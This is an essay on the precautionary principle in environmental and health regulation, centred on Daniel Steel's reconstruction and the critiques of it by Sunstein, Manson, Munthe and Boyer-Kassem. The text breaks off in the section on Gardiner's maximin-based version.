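# Consistency and Proportionality in the Precautionary Principle

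## What the precautionary principle says and why critics say it forbids everything

The precautionary principle is a family of rules for dealing with threats that science has not yet confirmed. Some of these rules forbid a government to use uncertainty about a serious threat as an excuse for doing nothing. Others go further and require it to take precautions. The everyday version is "better safe than sorry". Much of the principle's appeal comes from the history of regulation, in which authorities often disregarded possible harms because nobody had proved the causal link. Asbestos is the usual example. By the time researchers had established its connection with lung disease, it was often too late to prevent severe damage, according to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Precautionary Principles*.

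Turner and Hartzell's *The Lack of Clarity in the Precautionary Principle* (2004) dates the principle's first major appearance in a treaty to 1987, when the countries bordering the North Sea adopted a version of it to regulate pollutants. Agreements on chlorofluorocarbons, biodiversity and climate change also contain it. Yet Daniel Steel, a philosopher of science who wants to defend the principle, calls it "notoriously difficult to define" in *Philosophy and the Precautionary Principle* (2014). He wrote the book partly because he thought the principle's defenders had answered the basic objections badly.

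### Rio and Wingspread

Most discussions start from two texts, one of which is Principle 15 of the United Nations' *Rio Declaration on Environment and Development* (1992). In it, states agreed that where there are "threats of serious or irreversible damage", "lack of full scientific certainty" should not be a reason to postpone cost-effective measures against environmental degradation.

Six years later 32 people, among them scientists, lawyers, treaty negotiators and activists, met at Wingspread and agreed on a bolder statement. The Science and Environmental Health Network's *Wingspread Conference on the Precautionary Principle* (1998) contains the full text. The statement calls for precautionary measures whenever an activity "raises threats of harm to human health or the environment", even if science has not fully established some of the cause and effect relationships. The proponent of the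 activity, not the public, bears the burden of proof. Whoever applies the principle must do so openly and democratically and examine every alternative, "including no action".

The Rio text applies only when the damage would be serious or irreversible, and it includes a cost proviso, while the Wingspread text has neither limit. The larger difference is that the Wingspread participants wanted people to act, whereas Principle 15 only rules out scientific uncertainty as a reason for delay. As Turner and Hartzell note, a polluter who takes no precautions at all therefore complies with the principle as long as he never mentions scientific uncertainty.

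### The parts of a precautionary rule

In 2002 the philosopher Neil Manson found that these differing versions share a common structure, which Turner and Hartzell summarise. Each has a harm condition (Manson calls it the "damage condition"), which fixes how bad a possible outcome must be before the rule applies. Each also has a knowledge condition, which fixes how well supported the link between the activity and the harm must be, and a recommended precaution. Specifying all three produces an if-then rule, which is a *version* of the principle.

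Each part of the principle can be filled in many ways. Manson's review of *Philosophy and the Precautionary Principle* for Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews gives examples. The harm condition might be "causing catastrophic damage" or "causing irreversible damage". The knowledge condition might require precedents indicating that the technology causes the effect, or only that nobody has proved beyond reasonable doubt that it doesn't. The precaution could be a ban, a postponement or just more research.

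Steel gives two rules with the same harm condition that show how much these choices matter. Under the first, the authorities should ban an activity if it might lead to irreversible harm. Under the second, they should replace an activity with an alternative, where feasible, if there is some scientific evidence that it will lead to irreversible harm. Suppose there are only theoretical grounds for thinking that a new pesticide could wipe out a species of bee. The first rule requires a ban now. The second does not apply until there is scientific evidence, and even then farmers may keep spraying if no feasible alternative exists.

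The official texts leave much of this unspecified. Turner and Hartzell complain that all three parts of the Wingspread version are vague, including the remedy. A "precautionary measure" could mean abstaining from the activity, making the harm less likely, reducing its size, or arranging in advance to repair the damage.

### The dilemma

Critics usually argue that the principle is either trivial or incoherent, an argument Steel calls the dilemma objection. On a weak reading, uncertainty does not justify inaction in the face of serious threats. Critics accept this as true but consider it trivial, because no reasonable person demands complete certainty before taking precautions. On a strong reading, any scientifically plausible and serious hazard requires precaution. Critics consider this incoherent because precautions create hazards of their own, so the principle forbids the same steps it recommends.

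In *The Paralyzing Principle*, the legal scholar Cass Sunstein (2002) sets the weak reading aside in a few lines because he finds it so sensible. People buckle their seatbelts and buy smoke detectors, and he sees nothing controversial in regulators taking similar precautions. He moves on a little too quickly, because a rule is trivial in practice only if everyone already follows it. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes many historical cases in which there was some evidence of harm, but opponents of regulation still argued against acting because nobody had irrefutably proved the link. Steel builds the first part of his reconstruction on that observation.

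The weak reading may have a different defect. In *Reply to Sandin* (2006), the bioethicist Søren Holm asks how anyone could know that a measure is "cost-effective", as the Rio text requires, when the science is uncertain enough for the principle to apply. The question is hard to answer if "cost-effective" means that benefits must exceed costs. It is much easier if the term means the cheapest way of cutting a given amount of pollution, which a regulator can often work out without knowing how much damage the pollution does.

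Still, most of the criticism targets the strong reading. Sunstein takes it to require regulation whenever there is a possible risk to health, safety or the environment, even if the evidence is speculative and the economic costs are high. To keep this from being absurd, he adds only a minimal threshold of scientific plausibility. He criticizes the rule for giving no guidance rather than for being too strict, since "it forbids all courses of action, including inaction".

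The argument rests on the ways regulation can itself cause deaths. It can take away benefits. Long testing before a drug reaches the market protects patients from bad drugs, but it also keeps good ones from people who need them. Regulation can also replace one hazard with another. A country that gives up nuclear power will probably burn more coal, and the materials that replace asbestos carry risks too. Finally, richer people tend to be healthier, so a costly regulation may shorten lives by lowering incomes. Sunstein cites estimates of one statistical life lost for every $7 million, $15 million or $50 million of regulatory spending. He does not endorse any of these figures and grants that researchers dispute the whole mechanism, but this hardly matters for his argument because speculative evidence is enough under the strong principle.

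Sunstein offers a psychological explanation for why so many people still find the principle usable. People feel losses more keenly than forgone gains, and they worry about the hazards that come most easily to mind. The principle seems to give them guidance only because they have just some of the relevant effects "on screen".

Manson reaches a similar conclusion with a shorter argument. He considers a version he calls the "catastrophe principle", in which the harm is catastrophic and the knowledge condition is mere epistemic possibility, meaning that for all anyone knows, the activity could lead to the catastrophe. As Turner and Hartzell explain, he compares it with Pascal's wager, the argument that the bare possibility of eternal punishment is reason enough to believe in God. The classic reply is that other gods are possible too, including one who rewards people for proportioning their beliefs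 to the evidence and punishes those who believe in order to be safe. Similarly, for all anyone knows, any precaution could itself eventually lead to catastrophe, so the principle forbids the precaution as well as the activity.

A defender has to answer these two arguments differently. Manson's applies to every conceivable remedy, whatever the facts about it, but it depends on a knowledge condition so weak that anything satisfies it. A sensible defender can answer it by dropping the catastrophe principle, with little loss. Sunstein's is harder to answer because it relies on real side effects with some evidence behind them, such as the greater use of coal that follows bans on nuclear power.

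### One rule, applied twice

Sunstein's arsenic case shows the mechanism in numbers. In the early 2000s the United States allowed 50 parts per billion of arsenic in drinking water, and the Clinton administration had proposed cutting the limit to 10. Take the following version of the principle, made up for the purpose but with all of its parts filled in:

> If at least one serious scientific estimate attributes ten or more deaths a year to a drinking-water standard, the regulator must not have that standard.

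1. The regulator looks at the existing limit of 50 parts per billion. In the worst-case scenario that Sunstein reports, over 100 people a year might die because of it. The harm condition holds and so does the knowledge condition, so the rule excludes the limit. The alternative on the table is 10 parts per billion, and the rule in effect demands it.
2. The regulator now looks at the limit of 10. It would cost over $200 million a year. At one death for every $7 million, that makes about 29 deaths a year (Sunstein puts it at perhaps 30), and at $15 million it still makes 13. Both conditions hold again, and the rule prohibits the measure it has just demanded.
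3. If the regulator goes back to the limit of 50, step 1 applies as before.

Someone who doubts the link between wealth and health can reach step 2 another way. The Environmental Protection Agency worried that expensive tap water would drive households to private wells, which are highly contaminated.

The rule applies to 29 deaths just as it does to 100, and it provides no way to compare them. A comparison might favor tightening the limit, since 100 deaths are worse than 29. But Sunstein also reports that the stricter standard might save as few as six lives a year, in which case the comparison could favor leaving the limit alone. A regulator who makes this comparison is using something like the risk assessment and cost-benefit analysis that the people at Wingspread blamed for giving new products the benefit of the doubt.

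Sunstein's example does not fully support his claim that the principle blocks regulation, non-regulation "and everything in between". His figures do not cover a limit of, say, 30 parts per billion, which might pass the rule above on both counts. The wider claim follows only from his own harm condition, which any possible risk to health satisfies, and a precautionary rule with a higher threshold would forbid less.

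Defenders of the principle reply that Sunstein is attacking a straw man, according to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, which takes the point from Alan Randall. They say he assumes that any risk at all triggers the principle and that the risks of acting and of not acting are roughly equal, whereas most formulations mention severe dangers and, in the historical cases, one risk was much greater than the other.

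The rejoinder is right that many formulations have a higher trigger, but not all do. Holm quotes the 1992 convention on the Baltic Sea, whose parties must take preventive measures when there is reason to assume that a substance may damage "amenities", even without conclusive evidence. In a 2002 paper, he and John Harris also attacked a version restricted to serious harm that is both irreversible and irremediable. Nor does the argument need the risks to be equal, as long as the smaller one is large enough to count. In the arsenic case, one worst case is more than three times the other, and the rule still excludes both options.

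### Three replies that fall short

One common repair is a *de minimis* condition, which requires a minimum of evidence before the principle applies. This rules out Manson's catastrophe principle, since a bare possibility of catastrophe no longer counts. Steel rejects it as a general answer because the side effects of a precaution may meet the same standard of evidence, in which case the principle still recommends both for and against the precaution. For example, the harms from coal plants that replace nuclear reactors would meet quite a demanding threshold.

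Requiring enough evidence to exclude the side effects also creates a problem. Turner and Hartzell point out that the more evidence the knowledge condition requires, the less the principle applies under scientific uncertainty, which is what it was meant for. Holm uses genetically modified plants to show the difficulty with a low threshold. Just before anyone produced the first such plant, there were already risks with a reasonable scientific foundation, even if that foundation was mostly extrapolation, because there was little else to go on. The same was true at every later stage, so a threshold low enough to permit early precautionary action could have stopped the development at each step.

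The Swedish philosopher Per Sandin answered the charge of incoherence differently. In *The Precautionary Principle and the Concept of Precaution* (2004), he argued that a precaution is always a precaution with respect to something. He applied this idea to the charge in *A Paradox Out of Context* (2006), a response to Harris and Holm. His example, as Steel relates it, is a surgeon who prescribes antibiotics before an operation. The relevant danger is infection, and the prescription is precautionary only with respect to infection. Heavy use of antibiotics also breeds resistant bacteria, but that danger belongs to another context. On his view, the contradiction disappears once people read the principle in its proper context.

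Steel objects that nothing justifies deciding in a context that leaves out plausible and significant harms of the proposed action. Anyone drawing up guidelines for antibiotic use, for example, ought to consider resistance. Worse, by defending the principle this way, Sandin comes close to conceding Sunstein's diagnosis that the principle looks workable because people focus on a single threat and ignore the rest.

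On a more charitable reading, Sandin's point is that every decision rule runs into trouble when the framing changes. A doctor who asks about one patient, for example, may get a different answer from a health authority that asks about all patients of that kind. If that were the whole problem, the precautionary principle would be no worse off than its rivals. Steel replies that the critics' objection does not depend on a change of framing. Even if the only question is what the best practice for prescribing antibiotics is, the principle recommends both for and against prescribing them. This seems correct, and in the arsenic example too, one regulator faces one choice throughout.

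The last quick reply draws on a distinction from moral philosophy between doing harm and failing to prevent it. Many people think doing harm is worse, as murder is worse than not rescuing someone. *Doing, Allowing, and Precaution* (Hourdequin 2007) finds this distinction beneath certain versions of the principle. It appeals to defenders because, if harms that people cause weigh more than benefits they fail to provide, the two no longer cancel out and the principle can favor one option over another.

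Unfortunately, the distinction between doing harm and failing to prevent it tends to count against the regulations that the principle mainly exists to justify. Steel observes that a regulation is something a government does. If a stricter arsenic limit pushes families onto contaminated wells, the government has contributed to harming them, whereas if it keeps the old limit, it has at most failed to protect people from arsenic. The duty not to do harm then weighs against the stricter limit, and the case for it has to rest on the duty to protect, which was supposed to be weaker.

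Steel's argument is less decisive where the state must approve a product before anyone can sell it. A regulator who licenses a dangerous drug also acts, and on the usual view a patient who dies waiting for a licence has only gone without a benefit. The philosopher Stephen John defends roughly this position, arguing that certain regulatory decisions are worse when they lead to harm than when they lead to forgone benefits. His position may deal with the case of delayed drugs, but it doesn't help with the coal smoke that follows a ban on nuclear power, because the ban causes harm and does not just withhold a benefit.

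### What an adequate answer must do

Defenders also say that precautions should be proportionate to the risk and that a ban is only one option among many. Steel thinks proportionality is the key to the problem, but that invoking it is not enough. The critics never assumed that every precaution is a ban. In the arsenic case, the measure was only a tighter limit, and the rule still counted against it. A defender who appeals to proportionality therefore needs a test that separates the precautions a rule can support from those it undermines. The test must hold the threat and the precaution to the same standard, use a single framing of the choice, and take side effects into account.

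It also has to leave the principle with something to recommend when the choice is hard. Steel points out that a rule which applies only where a precaution is nearly free and sure to work avoids contradiction but risks being trivial, because almost any theory of decision would give the same advice there. Turner and Hartzell doubt that anyone can avoid both problems. They argue that more precise formulations are more exposed to decisive objections, and conclude that the principle can be made clear only by making it less plausible. Martin Peterson, a decision theorist, goes further and claims to have proved formally that every serious version conflicts with reasonable conditions on rational choice. Sunstein did not reject precaution entirely, and later proposed a narrower principle for catastrophic risks. Steel's own proposal keeps the wider scope and requires every precaution to be one that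 the principle does not itself prohibit.

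## Daniel Steel's reconstruction of the principle

Steel published his answer to the dilemma in a 2013 article and expanded it into the book, published in September 2014 but dated 2015. He also wanted to solve a second problem, that different authors have attached conflicting ideas to the precautionary principle. Some identify it with maximin, the rule of choosing the option whose worst outcome is least bad. Others identify it with minimax regret, the rule of choosing the option whose largest possible shortfall from the best achievable result is smallest. These rules can lead to different policies, so a principle meant to guide policy can't be both.

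Some defenders of the precautionary principle accept that it is not unified. Lauren Hartzell-Nichols proposes many precautionary principles, each for its own set of circumstances, while Jordan and O'Riordan treat the principle as a "repository" of adventurous ideas. Steel replies that something must make all these ideas precautionary. If nobody can say what it is, a treaty that adopts the principle doesn't commit states to anything in particular. His account combines a rule about which decision rules to use, an adjustable if-then rule and a requirement of proportion.

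### A rule about rules

Steel's meta-precautionary principle requires decision-makers to avoid any decision rule that scientific uncertainty can paralyze. He calls it "meta" because it restricts the kinds of rule a regulator may use to choose between policies but does not itself choose between them. For example, it cannot settle whether she should allow 50, 10 or 5 parts per billion of arsenic in drinking water.

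Steel answers the charge that the weak version of the principle is trivial by arguing that it excludes a method people actually use, which is sole reliance on cost-benefit analysis. According to Manson's review in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, Steel takes such analysis to justify a precaution only if someone can show that its expected benefits outweigh its expected costs. When scientists cannot estimate the benefits, nobody can show this, and the precaution is delayed. Economists dispute this description of their method, but if it is accurate, the weak version has practical consequences.

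The meta-precautionary principle gives little detail on its own. The philosopher Colin Klein follows the 2013 article in treating the precautionary principle as a higher-order norm of this kind, and he expects laws based on it to be less fine-grained than one would hope.

The principle's reach also depends on what counts as scientific uncertainty. Decision theorists usually speak of risk when someone knows the possible outcomes and their probabilities, and of uncertainty when some of that knowledge is missing. Many writers confine the precautionary principle to cases of uncertainty in this sense. Steel disagrees, as Thomas Boyer-Kassem (2019) explains in his *Review of the book Philosophy and the Precautionary Principle*. Steel defines scientific uncertainty as the lack of a model with well-confirmed predictive success at the task in question, and holds that it comes in degrees.

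Suppose a computer model of bee populations gives a 2% chance that a new pesticide will wipe out a species. On the traditional division, the regulator faces a risk because she has a probability, but on Steel's definition she still faces uncertainty if nobody has checked the model against real colonies. This seems sensible, since otherwise she could escape the meta-precautionary principle by citing an untested probability. But confirmation comes in degrees, so the definition gives her no clear point at which the uncertainty ends.

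Steel's account also blurs the line between precaution and ordinary risk aversion. Boyer-Kassem gives the example of someone who would rather lose $1 for certain than take an even chance of winning or losing $1,000. The gamble is slightly better on average, but she wants to avoid the large loss. If losing $1,000 counts as a catastrophe, the precautionary principle seems to support her choice. Boyer-Kassem regrets that Steel never says whether the principle extends risk aversion to cases without reliable probabilities or is something different.

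### How the parts constrain each other

The if-then rule, which Steel calls the "tripod", combines a harm condition, a knowledge condition and a recommended precaution. Like several earlier authors, he lets all three vary from case to case. Sandin had added a fourth element, the strength of the recommendation, so that a precaution might be mandatory or merely permissible. Steel leaves it out because he separates what the principle recommends from whether people ought to follow it on a given occasion.

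What keeps the choice of version from being arbitrary is supposed to be proportionality, the idea that more plausible and more severe threats justify more aggressive precautions. Steel divides it into two requirements:

- *Consistency*: the version of the principle that justifies a precaution must not also recommend against it.
- *Efficiency*: among the precautions that a version can consistently recommend, the less costly should be preferred.

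Cost therefore matters only when choosing among measures that have passed the consistency test. Efficiency also does not favor token measures, as long as one reads it together with the version of the principle in use. If that version calls for a significant restriction of an activity, a tax of a few cents does not satisfy it, however cheap the tax is.

The meta-precautionary principle limits the other two parts. It excludes versions whose knowledge condition is so strict that unsettled science can never meet it. It also governs efficiency, because comparing costs can become another excuse for delay. Suppose two ways of reducing a pollutant both pass the consistency test, but economists disagree about which is cheaper. If a regulator waits for the economists to agree, people may be exposed for as long as if she had waited for toxicologists to agree. Under Steel's account, she should choose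 one of the two without waiting for the economists.

According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Steel recommends two steps for finding a suitable version of the principle. The decision-maker first chooses a safety target and defines the harm condition as a failure to meet it. She then picks the least stringent knowledge condition that still gives a version she can apply consistently. The second step fits the meta-precautionary principle, because a stricter knowledge condition than necessary would leave more threats unaddressed while the science is unsettled.

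### Running the consistency test

The test works as a short procedure:

1. Write down a version of the principle with all three parts filled in.
2. Apply it to the activity that seems dangerous. If the activity doesn't meet the conditions, the version recommends nothing.
3. If the activity does meet them, apply the same version to the proposed precaution, with the same standards of harm and evidence.
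4. If the version doesn't exclude the precaution, the precaution passes. If it does, change the knowledge condition, the harm condition or the precaution and start again.

The arsenic rule from the previous section fails at the fourth step because it excludes both the existing limit and the stricter one. The regulator can try to repair it in three ways.

She can raise the harm condition from 10 deaths a year to 50. The existing limit still fails, because its worst case is over 100 deaths, but the stricter limit now passes with about 29 deaths.

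She can change the precaution. If every $7 million spent causes one death, any method of reaching the stricter limit for less than $70 million a year would cause fewer than ten deaths a year, so the original rule would allow it. But engineers may not have such a method.

Or she can raise the knowledge condition and require every serious estimate, not just one, to put the deaths at ten or more. The stricter limit now passes, because at the most favorable rate Sunstein cites, one death for every $50 million, its cost of just over $200 million a year causes only about four deaths. But the existing limit passes too, because on the lowest estimate, tightening it would save only six lives a year. Since both limits pass, the contradiction is gone, but the rule no longer recommends anything.

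A stricter evidence standard can keep the principle from recommending anything in this way whenever the evidence for the threat is no better than the evidence for the side effects. In the arsenic case, this result also violates the meta-precautionary principle, because the estimates range from six deaths to over 100 due to scientific uncertainty, and this spread prevents the new rule from applying. The regulator therefore has a reason to raise the evidence standard for consistency and a reason to keep it low to satisfy the meta-precautionary principle. Whether any standard meets both requirements depends on the facts of the case, so Steel has good reason not to fix one in advance.

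### Who sets the target

The first repair worked, but it looks suspicious because the science gives no reason to prefer a threshold of 50 deaths to one of ten. A regulator who disliked the stricter limit could choose 150, and the principle would then recommend nothing. Steel's two steps make this a little harder because the regulator, who still chooses the safety target, has to do so before adjusting the knowledge condition.

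The Swedish philosopher Christian Munthe's main objection to Steel, in *Precaution, Bioethics and Normative Justification* (2015), is that consistency and efficiency limit the measures a given version of the principle can justify but don't help anyone decide which version to adopt. Countless ways of setting the harm and knowledge conditions lead to proportionate measures, and those measures can differ enormously in what Munthe calls the "price of precaution". He thinks that only an ethics of risk can determine which version to adopt, and that Steel has tried to do without one.

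An appendix to the book states the three-part rule formally and, according to Boyer-Kassem, contains an important uniqueness theorem about suitable versions of the principle. One kind of uniqueness is easy to see in the two-step method. If the possible knowledge conditions are ordered from loose to strict, at most one can be the loosest that passes for a given target and precaution. But this doesn't answer Munthe's complaint, which concerns the choice of the target.

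Munthe also thinks Steel overstates what consistency does when he claims that it would "eliminate versions of PP that ban everything". Munthe replies that consistency is a test of precautions, so a version that bans every option merely fails to justify any measure. He compares it with a rule against needlessly torturing unicorns, which may be valid but never applies. He prefers a separate requirement that a plausible version not systematically ban all options. Steel regards this as a misunderstanding of consistency, but Munthe thinks the two requirements could easily be combined.

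Munthe seems to be right about the logic. If anything, his unicorn comparison understates the problem with a version that bans everything. Nobody ever meets a unicorn, but a regulator who accepted such a version would act wrongly whatever she did about arsenic. Steel could add Munthe's requirement without changing much of the rest of his theory.

### When no version passes

In some contexts, no version of the principle can consistently recommend a particular action, so the principle cannot justify that action there. Steel mentions preemptive war as an example, in particular the American invasion of Iraq in 2003.

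One can fill in the reasoning roughly as follows. Suppose a supporter of the invasion of Iraq argued that nobody should wait for proof of Iraqi weapons that might kill many thousands of people. His version of the precautionary principle needs a knowledge condition that incomplete intelligence reports can satisfy. But an invasion could also kill many thousands of people, and the evidence for that is at least as good, so the same version rules out the invasion. If he tightens the knowledge condition, the threat from the weapons will fail it before the threat from the invasion does, because the evidence that wars kill people is much stronger than the evidence for the weapons was.

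He might instead raise the harm condition to a nuclear attack that kills millions, and hope that an invasion would not cause that much harm. But he would need a very loose knowledge condition to include such an attack, and a condition that loose would probably also include the possibility that the invasion leads to a wider regional war with a similar death toll. His best chance is to choose a different precaution, such as weapons inspections, which could pass a test that an invasion fails.

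This result means that nobody can justify the invasion by appeal to precaution. It does not prohibit the war, because other arguments, such as a claim of self-defense, would need separate treatment. It still answers part of Sunstein's complaint that the strong principle gives no guidance. Under Steel's procedure, a contradiction counts against the particular measure that produced it, and the regulator can look for a different measure.

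### Climate change and the carbon tax

Steel's main example of a measure that passes is a carbon tax. The version of the precautionary principle he favors, which Boyer-Kassem quotes, applies when an activity can lead to catastrophe through a scientifically plausible mechanism. The recommended precaution is to phase out the activity or restrict it significantly.

This version calls for restricting greenhouse gas emissions. The mechanism is scientifically plausible, and Steel considers it reasonable to call the possible effects catastrophic because "many millions of people could suffer severely harmful outcomes". The same version doesn't exclude the carbon tax. Manson reports that Steel relies on estimates that an effective tax would reduce world output by 1 to 3.5% by 2050. If the world economy would otherwise grow by 3% a year, it would reach the same size four to fourteen months later with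 the tax. Steel finds "little basis" for the idea that this would be an economic catastrophe.

An immediate ban on all fossil fuels would probably fail the same test. Farmers need fuel and fertilizer, and cities need trucks to bring in food, so there is a plausible mechanism by which an overnight ban could lead to mass starvation. The procedure can therefore distinguish a moderate restriction from an extreme one without a separate rule that precautions should be moderate.

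In this case, a suitable knowledge condition is that there be a plausible mechanism for the harm. Steel argues that emissions meet this condition and the tax doesn't. Requiring only that harm be possible would rule out the tax as well as the emissions, as Manson's argument against the catastrophe principle showed, while requiring proof would delay action until the damage was under way.

That argument depends heavily on the word "catastrophe", which Manson complains that Steel never defines. The concept is still unclear even though most people would call the worst effects of climate change catastrophic and a 1% loss of output not catastrophic. Manson asks what makes something a health or an economic catastrophe, and how to compare the two. He finds the same problem with "irreversible", which Steel in practice uses for damage that takes a long time to recover from, without indicating how long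 is too long.

Sunstein's disputed link between wealth and health shows how much could depend on the definition of catastrophe. World output was roughly $80 trillion a year when the book appeared, and 3.5% of that is $2.8 trillion. Losing that much would cause 400,000 deaths a year at one death for every $7 million, or 56,000 at one for every $50 million. These figures are not forecasts, since nobody designed the rates for the world economy, but Steel's version requires only a plausible mechanism. Someone who accepts this one then has to decide whether 400,000 deaths a year, scattered around the world and visible only in statistics, amount to a catastrophe.

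Steel could reply that unchecked climate change would be far worse. This may well be true, but his version considers only whether each side's harms cross the threshold, not which side's are worse. He could also set the threshold at many millions of severe harms, which the worst climate scenarios would probably exceed and the tax would not. The carbon tax should therefore survive Manson's objection under most reasonable definitions. The objection would be a bigger problem for a drastic measure whose own side effects come close to the threshold.

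The comparison also involves people who live at different times. The estimated cost of the tax runs to 2050, while much of the harm from warming would come later. An economist who discounts future harms steeply enough might no longer consider them catastrophic. Steel argues for impartiality between generations, and Boyer-Kassem explains that his argument uses "sequential plans", policies that people carry out in stages over a long period. On Munthe's reading, the idea is that a rational planner must consider whether later generations will be willing to continue the policy. Munthe objects that they might continue it even if the original planners had discounted their interests, perhaps because they want to treat their own descendants better. If so, their willingness doesn't show that the plan was impartial.

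### The argument from past mistakes

The account so far explains how a precautionary rule can avoid contradiction, but not why anyone should want one. Steel argues for the rule from the history of regulation. His premise, as given in the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, is that if a systematic pattern of serious errors of a specific type has occurred, people should seek a corrective for that type of error. He is unconvinced by some defenders' ethical argument that health and the environment should take priority over economic values.

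He then has to show that most of the errors have been delays rather than excessive precaution. For delays, he can draw on collections such as *Late Lessons from Early Warnings* (2001), which documents slow responses to emerging threats and the lasting harm that followed. He also examines the cases that critics describe as excessive precaution and, according to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, finds that in many of them nobody introduced any regulation. Where regulations did exist, such as a warning label on American products containing saccharin, they were mostly narrow, did little harm and were fairly easy to reverse.

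Steel also explains the pattern by arguing that delay is more likely than precaution when an influential party stands to gain in the short term and the harm is uncertain or far away. This makes the argument stronger than a count of cases, since it gives a reason to expect the pattern to continue.

Still, the record may be less one-sided than it looks. Victims of asbestos can often be identified, but it is much harder to identify people who died because a regulator delayed a good drug, or who would have benefited from a product that a company abandoned. A historical survey can easily leave out mistakes of this kind.

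Manson accuses Steel of applying a double standard. Steel dismisses risk trade-off analysis, which studies the unintended effects of regulation, as "clearly biased" because it looks only at the harmful ones. Manson replies that this is an objection to the people who have practiced it, not to the method. Steel makes that distinction elsewhere, when he defends risk analysis against the charge of serving industry. Steel's own consistency test also requires a list of the harms that a precaution might cause, and a regulator would presumably get much of that list from risk trade-off analysts.

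Munthe points out that it is quite uncertain whether applying the principle would have led to better results, so the history can't support the principle without assuming part of the conclusion. He also thinks that Steel needs an ethical theory to show that the delays were errors worth correcting. Without one, he says, the whole theory "hangs in the air normatively speaking".

Steel has less need for an ethical theory in clear cases. Almost every ethical outlook, including the one behind cost-benefit analysis, can condemn decades of avoidable asbestos deaths, so he doesn't have to choose one. But he also wants to move environmental policy "toward greater balance", and nobody can tell how far to move it, or when it is balanced, without a view about how much economic loss is worth accepting to avoid a given harm.

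### Counting the same harm more than once

Manson suspects that Steel's correction goes too far. Steel wants the precautionary principle to be a procedural requirement, a decision rule and an epistemic rule, which affects how scientists draw conclusions from evidence. The epistemic part relies on the argument from inductive risk. A scientist who accepts a hypothesis has to decide how much evidence is enough, and this may legitimately depend on how bad a mistake would be. For example, she might accept weaker evidence that a chemical is toxic than she would for a claim about distant galaxies.

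Manson considers a genetically modified crop. Scientists who work in this precautionary way are more likely to report that the crop may be harmful. Their report goes to regulators whose government has told them to use some version of the precautionary principle. The regulators then judge the report by a version made for genetically modified crops. Manson thinks the possible harms have now been counted two or three times, which seems unfair to him.

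The triple count is doubtful, because the government's instruction only determines what kind of rule the regulators use and doesn't add weight to any particular harm. But a double count could easily happen. Toxicologists often take the dose that animals tolerate and divide it, usually by 100, to get an acceptable dose for people. If animals tolerate 10 milligrams per kilogram of body weight, the acceptable human dose is 0.1. The division already allows for people being more sensitive than animals. Suppose a regulator then treats anything above a tenth of the acceptable human dose as a threat, because animal tests are an uncertain guide to people. This raises the safety margin from 100 to 1,000 by counting the same doubt twice.

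Steel's theory contains some protection against this. On Manson's own account of the book, values may influence scientific method only if they never override the pursuit of truth. The consistency test also applies the same standards to the harms of a restriction, such as smaller harvests after a ban on a crop. But that helps only if the scientists have treated those harms with equal caution. If they lower their standard of evidence for toxic effects but not for food shortages, the regulator receives a one-sided report, and applying a consistent rule will not correct it. The remedy is probably for scientists to state which safety margins they have already included, so that regulators don't add them again.

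### How far the history reaches

Boyer-Kassem, who is otherwise convinced by the book, objects that Steel's principle covers much more than his historical evidence does. The mismatch appears in four places:

| | What the historical argument supports | How Steel uses the principle |
|---|---|---|
| Harm condition | Catastrophes | Flexible, with catastrophe as only one option |
| Knowledge condition | A plausible mechanism | No fixed standard of evidence |
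| Subject | Human health and the environment | Also preemptive war |
| Decision-maker | Public policy | Also a person deciding whether to ride a motorcycle without a helmet |

Boyer-Kassem allows that the wider uses may be justified. He suggests that someone who knows she overestimates her driving ability could use her own history to justify a personal rule of caution. In an earlier French review, *Le principe de précaution est-il bien raisonnable ?* (2016), he also asks whether the principle might apply to financial crises. But each extension needs its own evidence or argument, and he worries that the demands of precaution could become overwhelming if the principle's scope grows without limit.

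Of the two new subjects and settings in the table, war is a smaller problem for Steel's argument than it seems. He uses Iraq to illustrate what the principle cannot justify, which follows from the consistency requirement alone, without any claim that governments have historically been too slow to go to war. The flexible harm condition is a more serious gap, because a history of catastrophes doesn't show that regulators have been too slow to deal with moderate harms.

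Steel's explanation of the historical pattern suggests where his argument applies. If delay comes from influential parties who gain now while others bear an uncertain or distant harm later, the argument should extend to any field where decisions have that structure, not only health and the environment. Finance might well qualify. But someone would have to check the record in each field, and it could show too much precaution rather than too little. If it turned out that governments waging preemptive war had mostly attacked too soon, Steel's premise would call for a corrective against that kind of precaution.

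## Limiting the principle to catastrophes

Steel's historical evidence mostly concerns catastrophes, so one obvious response is to restrict the principle to them. Several writers had proposed this before his book, and it might also solve the problem of self-defeat. In the arsenic case, both limits may lead to deaths, but neither causes a catastrophe. The restricted principle would therefore apply to neither, and the regulator could compare 100 deaths with 29 in the ordinary way.

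Most precautions have side effects of this limited kind, but not all do. Steigleder, Graf Keyserlingk and Richter (2024), in *The Argument from Catastrophe in Climate Change*, argue that measures against global warming may carry catastrophic risks of their own. For instance, large parts of the world depend on artificial fertilizer, which manufacturers currently make with natural gas. Billions of poor people also need more energy and could stay poor if their governments gave up fossil fuels too early.

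A simple example with invented numbers illustrates this worry. A planner must choose between a fast and a slow phase-out of fossil fuels, and exactly one of three situations is real. The table shows her losses in each. One point stands for slightly slower economic growth, 80 points for a famine that kills hundreds of millions of people, and 100 points for a climate catastrophe that kills somewhat more.

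| | Neither danger is real | Only a fast phase-out prevents a climate catastrophe | A fast phase-out causes a famine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fast phase-out | 1 | 1 | 80 |
| Slow phase-out | 0 | 100 | 0 |

A rule that forbids any option with a possible loss above 50 points forbids both options. Limiting the principle to catastrophes does not help here, because the precaution could also cause one.

### Gardiner's core principle

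The philosopher Stephen Gardiner published the best-known narrow version in 2006. It uses maximin, which compares options only by their worst outcomes. An example in the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy shows why maximin is a poor rule for most decisions. One option yields either 7 or 6, and another yields either 15 or 5. Maximin picks the first because 6 is more than 5. It would do so even if the better outcome were 99% likely, which would make the first option worth 6.99 on average and the second 14.9.

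Gardiner therefore allows maximin only when four conditions hold:

- Nobody can know how likely the outcomes are, or any estimate is extremely insecure.
- The decision-makers care relatively little about gains above the minimum that maximin guarantees.
- The options that maximin rejects have unacceptable outcomes.
- The outcomes are realistic, so that only credible threats count.

He adapted these conditions from John Rawls, who imagined people choosing the principles of their society without knowing their own position in it. As Steigleder and colleagues retell the argument, the worst position under Rawls's principles would still be acceptable, whereas the worst under utilitarianism could be intolerable, and nobody could revise the choice later.

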